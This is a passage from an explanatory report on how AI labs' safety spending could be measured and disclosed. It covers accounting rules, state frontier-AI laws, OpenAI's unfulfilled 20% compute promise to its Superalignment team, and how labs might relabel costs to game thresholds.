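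For a lab that rents its computing as a cloud service, "other items" could be the largest entry. Suppose its research line is $10 billion, made up of $2 billion of pay, $1 billion of depreciation and $7 billion of rented computing. Investors would learn how much the lab paid its researchers, but not whether they worked on alignment or coding, and they would get no dollar breakdown of the $7 billion. If the lab switched to finance leases, more of its computing costs would appear in a required category, because the rule counts the amortization of leased equipment. Investors would see this extra detail only because the type of contract had changed, and they still wouldn't learn how the lab used the chips.

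FASB chose to have companies break down expenses by kind partly because deciding why a company incurred a cost is subjective. A salary counts as a salary whether the company assigns it to research or to customer service. Companies had also objected that a full breakdown of every function would be prohibitively expensive. Safety spending would raise both problems because safety is a purpose that spans the usual functions. The rule allows companies to publish more than it requires, so a listed lab could add a safety figure. Private companies such as OpenAI are exempt from both rules.

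US charities already have to report more of their spending by purpose. They must show the cost of their main programs, broken down by type of expense, and their tax return has a section for the expenses of their three largest programs. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024 includes that section. A charity that ran safety research as one of its largest programs would have to report what the research cost. But this return covers OpenAI's nonprofit, and the company that develops its models doesn't file one.

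### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically for frontier labs, but their main disclosure requirements don't include a spending figure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

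These duties cover a lab's plans, its safety failures and, in Illinois, an auditor's findings. They can reveal a missing safeguard that would be hard to see from a large safety budget, but they are less useful for detecting a gradual cut in research that no framework promised. The Illinois audits will also make one of the five safety costs compulsory, though a lab could still record the audit fees among its other professional costs.

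### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known figure a lab has given for its safety work is a share of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

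Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but the sources agreed on the main point, and five supported Leike's account. Most said the shortage got worse after Sutskever and other directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

One source also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The next table illustrates three readings the source mentioned, on the assumption that OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year when it made the promise and then tripled its capacity every year. That rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in the company's computing spending.

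| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| OpenAI's whole capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |

The most generous of these readings comes to 2% of the computing OpenAI would have had over the four years, and the other two come to 0.5% each. OpenAI promised a share of the computing it had already secured in 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of its total computing as the company grew. A fifth of all the computing in the table would be 800 units, 40 times the lowest reading.

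US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still keeping the promise, NDTV reported. Altman described the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

That wording covers safety efforts in general, while the 2023 announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI. It also leaves out the words that limited the promise to computing already secured. OpenAI has a fair point about the team, because it also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But if any safety work counts, OpenAI could reach much of the 20% by including filters, product testing and training from human feedback. The four years run until mid-2027, so the deadline hasn't passed if the promise is read as leaving most of the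 computing to the last year. There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team didn't get the computing it expected, but that evidence can't show how much OpenAI as a whole has used for safety.

Staff numbers have a similar weakness. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the cofounder John Schulman, who had left OpenAI's research on the safety of future, more general AI after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Meanwhile, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. If OpenAI had replaced every departing researcher with a product tester, its count of safety staff would have stayed the same while its research on controlling future systems shrank.

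Other promises don't specify an amount. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals do. Hosting them takes staff time and computing, and the cost would be spread across several lines of the accounts.

### How labs could game a counting rule

Some laws and proposals apply stricter rules to a model once its development passes a certain cost or amount of computing, which gives developers a reason to count as little as possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) illustrates the risk with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs V3 had partly learned from. The figure could be accurate under its own definition and still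 mislead readers about what such a model costs.

They therefore want developers to count all the technical work behind a model, including preparing data, training other models to teach it, and abandoned versions. They object to guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. They would exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others. But a developer could exploit this by openly releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest still counting anything the developer itself released within about six months.

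Casper and colleagues would let developers leave work out of their totals if it only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national security risks. Otherwise a developer close to a threshold might skip such work to stay below it. The exemption is sensible, but it gives developers a new reason to relabel other work as safety work.

Suppose stricter rules apply to models that cost at least $100 million to develop, and a lab spends $110 million on one, including $15 million on training from human feedback. If the lab could count that training as safety work, its development cost would fall to $95 million and the stricter rules would not apply. Casper and colleagues would not allow this if the training also improved the model's abilities. Under their principle, all of a joint cost counts as development and none of it as safety, as in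 the "none" row of the earlier example. They would also require the developer to justify each exemption in an itemized report that others can audit.

A published safety figure would give labs a reason to overcount safety spending, just as a cost threshold gives them a reason to undercount development spending. If neither rule had a strict definition, the lab could label the $15 million as safety spending both to stay below the threshold and to advertise a larger safety budget.

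Their method couldn't produce a complete safety budget even with honest reporting, because it covers only the technical costs of development. It leaves out labor and operations, including researchers' salaries and the cost of running filters and monitoring after release.

### Spending, computing share and test results

Dollars are the only unit that can combine all five safety costs. But spending measures effort, and it can fall for good reasons. If a lab replaced a $100 million filter with a $20 million one that blocked the same requests, its safety spending would drop by $80 million and its model would be just as safe. A fall in the price of computing could also lower safety spending without making the model less safe.

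Measuring safety spending as a share of computing avoids most of the problem with prices, and it suits research that depends on access to chips, as Superalignment's did. But it misses work done by people. Casper and colleagues point out that data written by people costs money but uses no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot. Similarly, a lab that replaced 50 human safety testers with an automated system would report a larger share of computing used for safety, even if the system found fewer problems.

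Test results come closest to showing how a model behaves, which is what the public wants to know. They can also show that an expensive safety program doesn't work. But a lab can choose easy tests or train a model to pass them, and a good score covers only the dangers the testers thought of. Research on controlling more advanced systems might not affect today's scores. Test results are therefore the best of the three measures for judging a model on sale, while spending and computing are better for judging whether a lab is preparing for later models.

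### Would a published figure help?

The argument against requiring a figure is that labs would relabel existing work before changing what they do. In the $1 billion project, a lab could raise its reported safety share from 3% to 23% by reclassifying its feedback training as safety spending. A careful lab that counted only the $30 million would look worse than a rival that also counted feedback training. Managers might also favor expensive safety work over cheaper work that did more good.

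Even an imperfect figure for safety spending could expose a broken promise or a sudden cut. OpenAI reassessed the Superalignment team's computing allocation every quarter, so it must have had some record of what the team received. If it had published that amount, outsiders could have seen within months how far the team was from the promised 20%. A lab that kept the same definition of safety spending would also find it hard to hide a large fall, even if the definition was too generous. Investors already use research spending totals that involve similar judgments.

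The risk that labs will relabel other costs as safety spending is a strong objection to reporting a single percentage, but it matters less for an itemized report. For the same project, a lab could report $30 million of work done only for safety, $200 million of shared training and $770 million of everything else, with staff and computing shown separately in each group. Readers could then decide how much of the $200 million to count as safety spending. As with token disclosure, the groups would need common definitions before anyone could compare labs, and some labs would still try to move costs into the safety-only group. But an auditor could check that smaller sum against staff records and computing logs.
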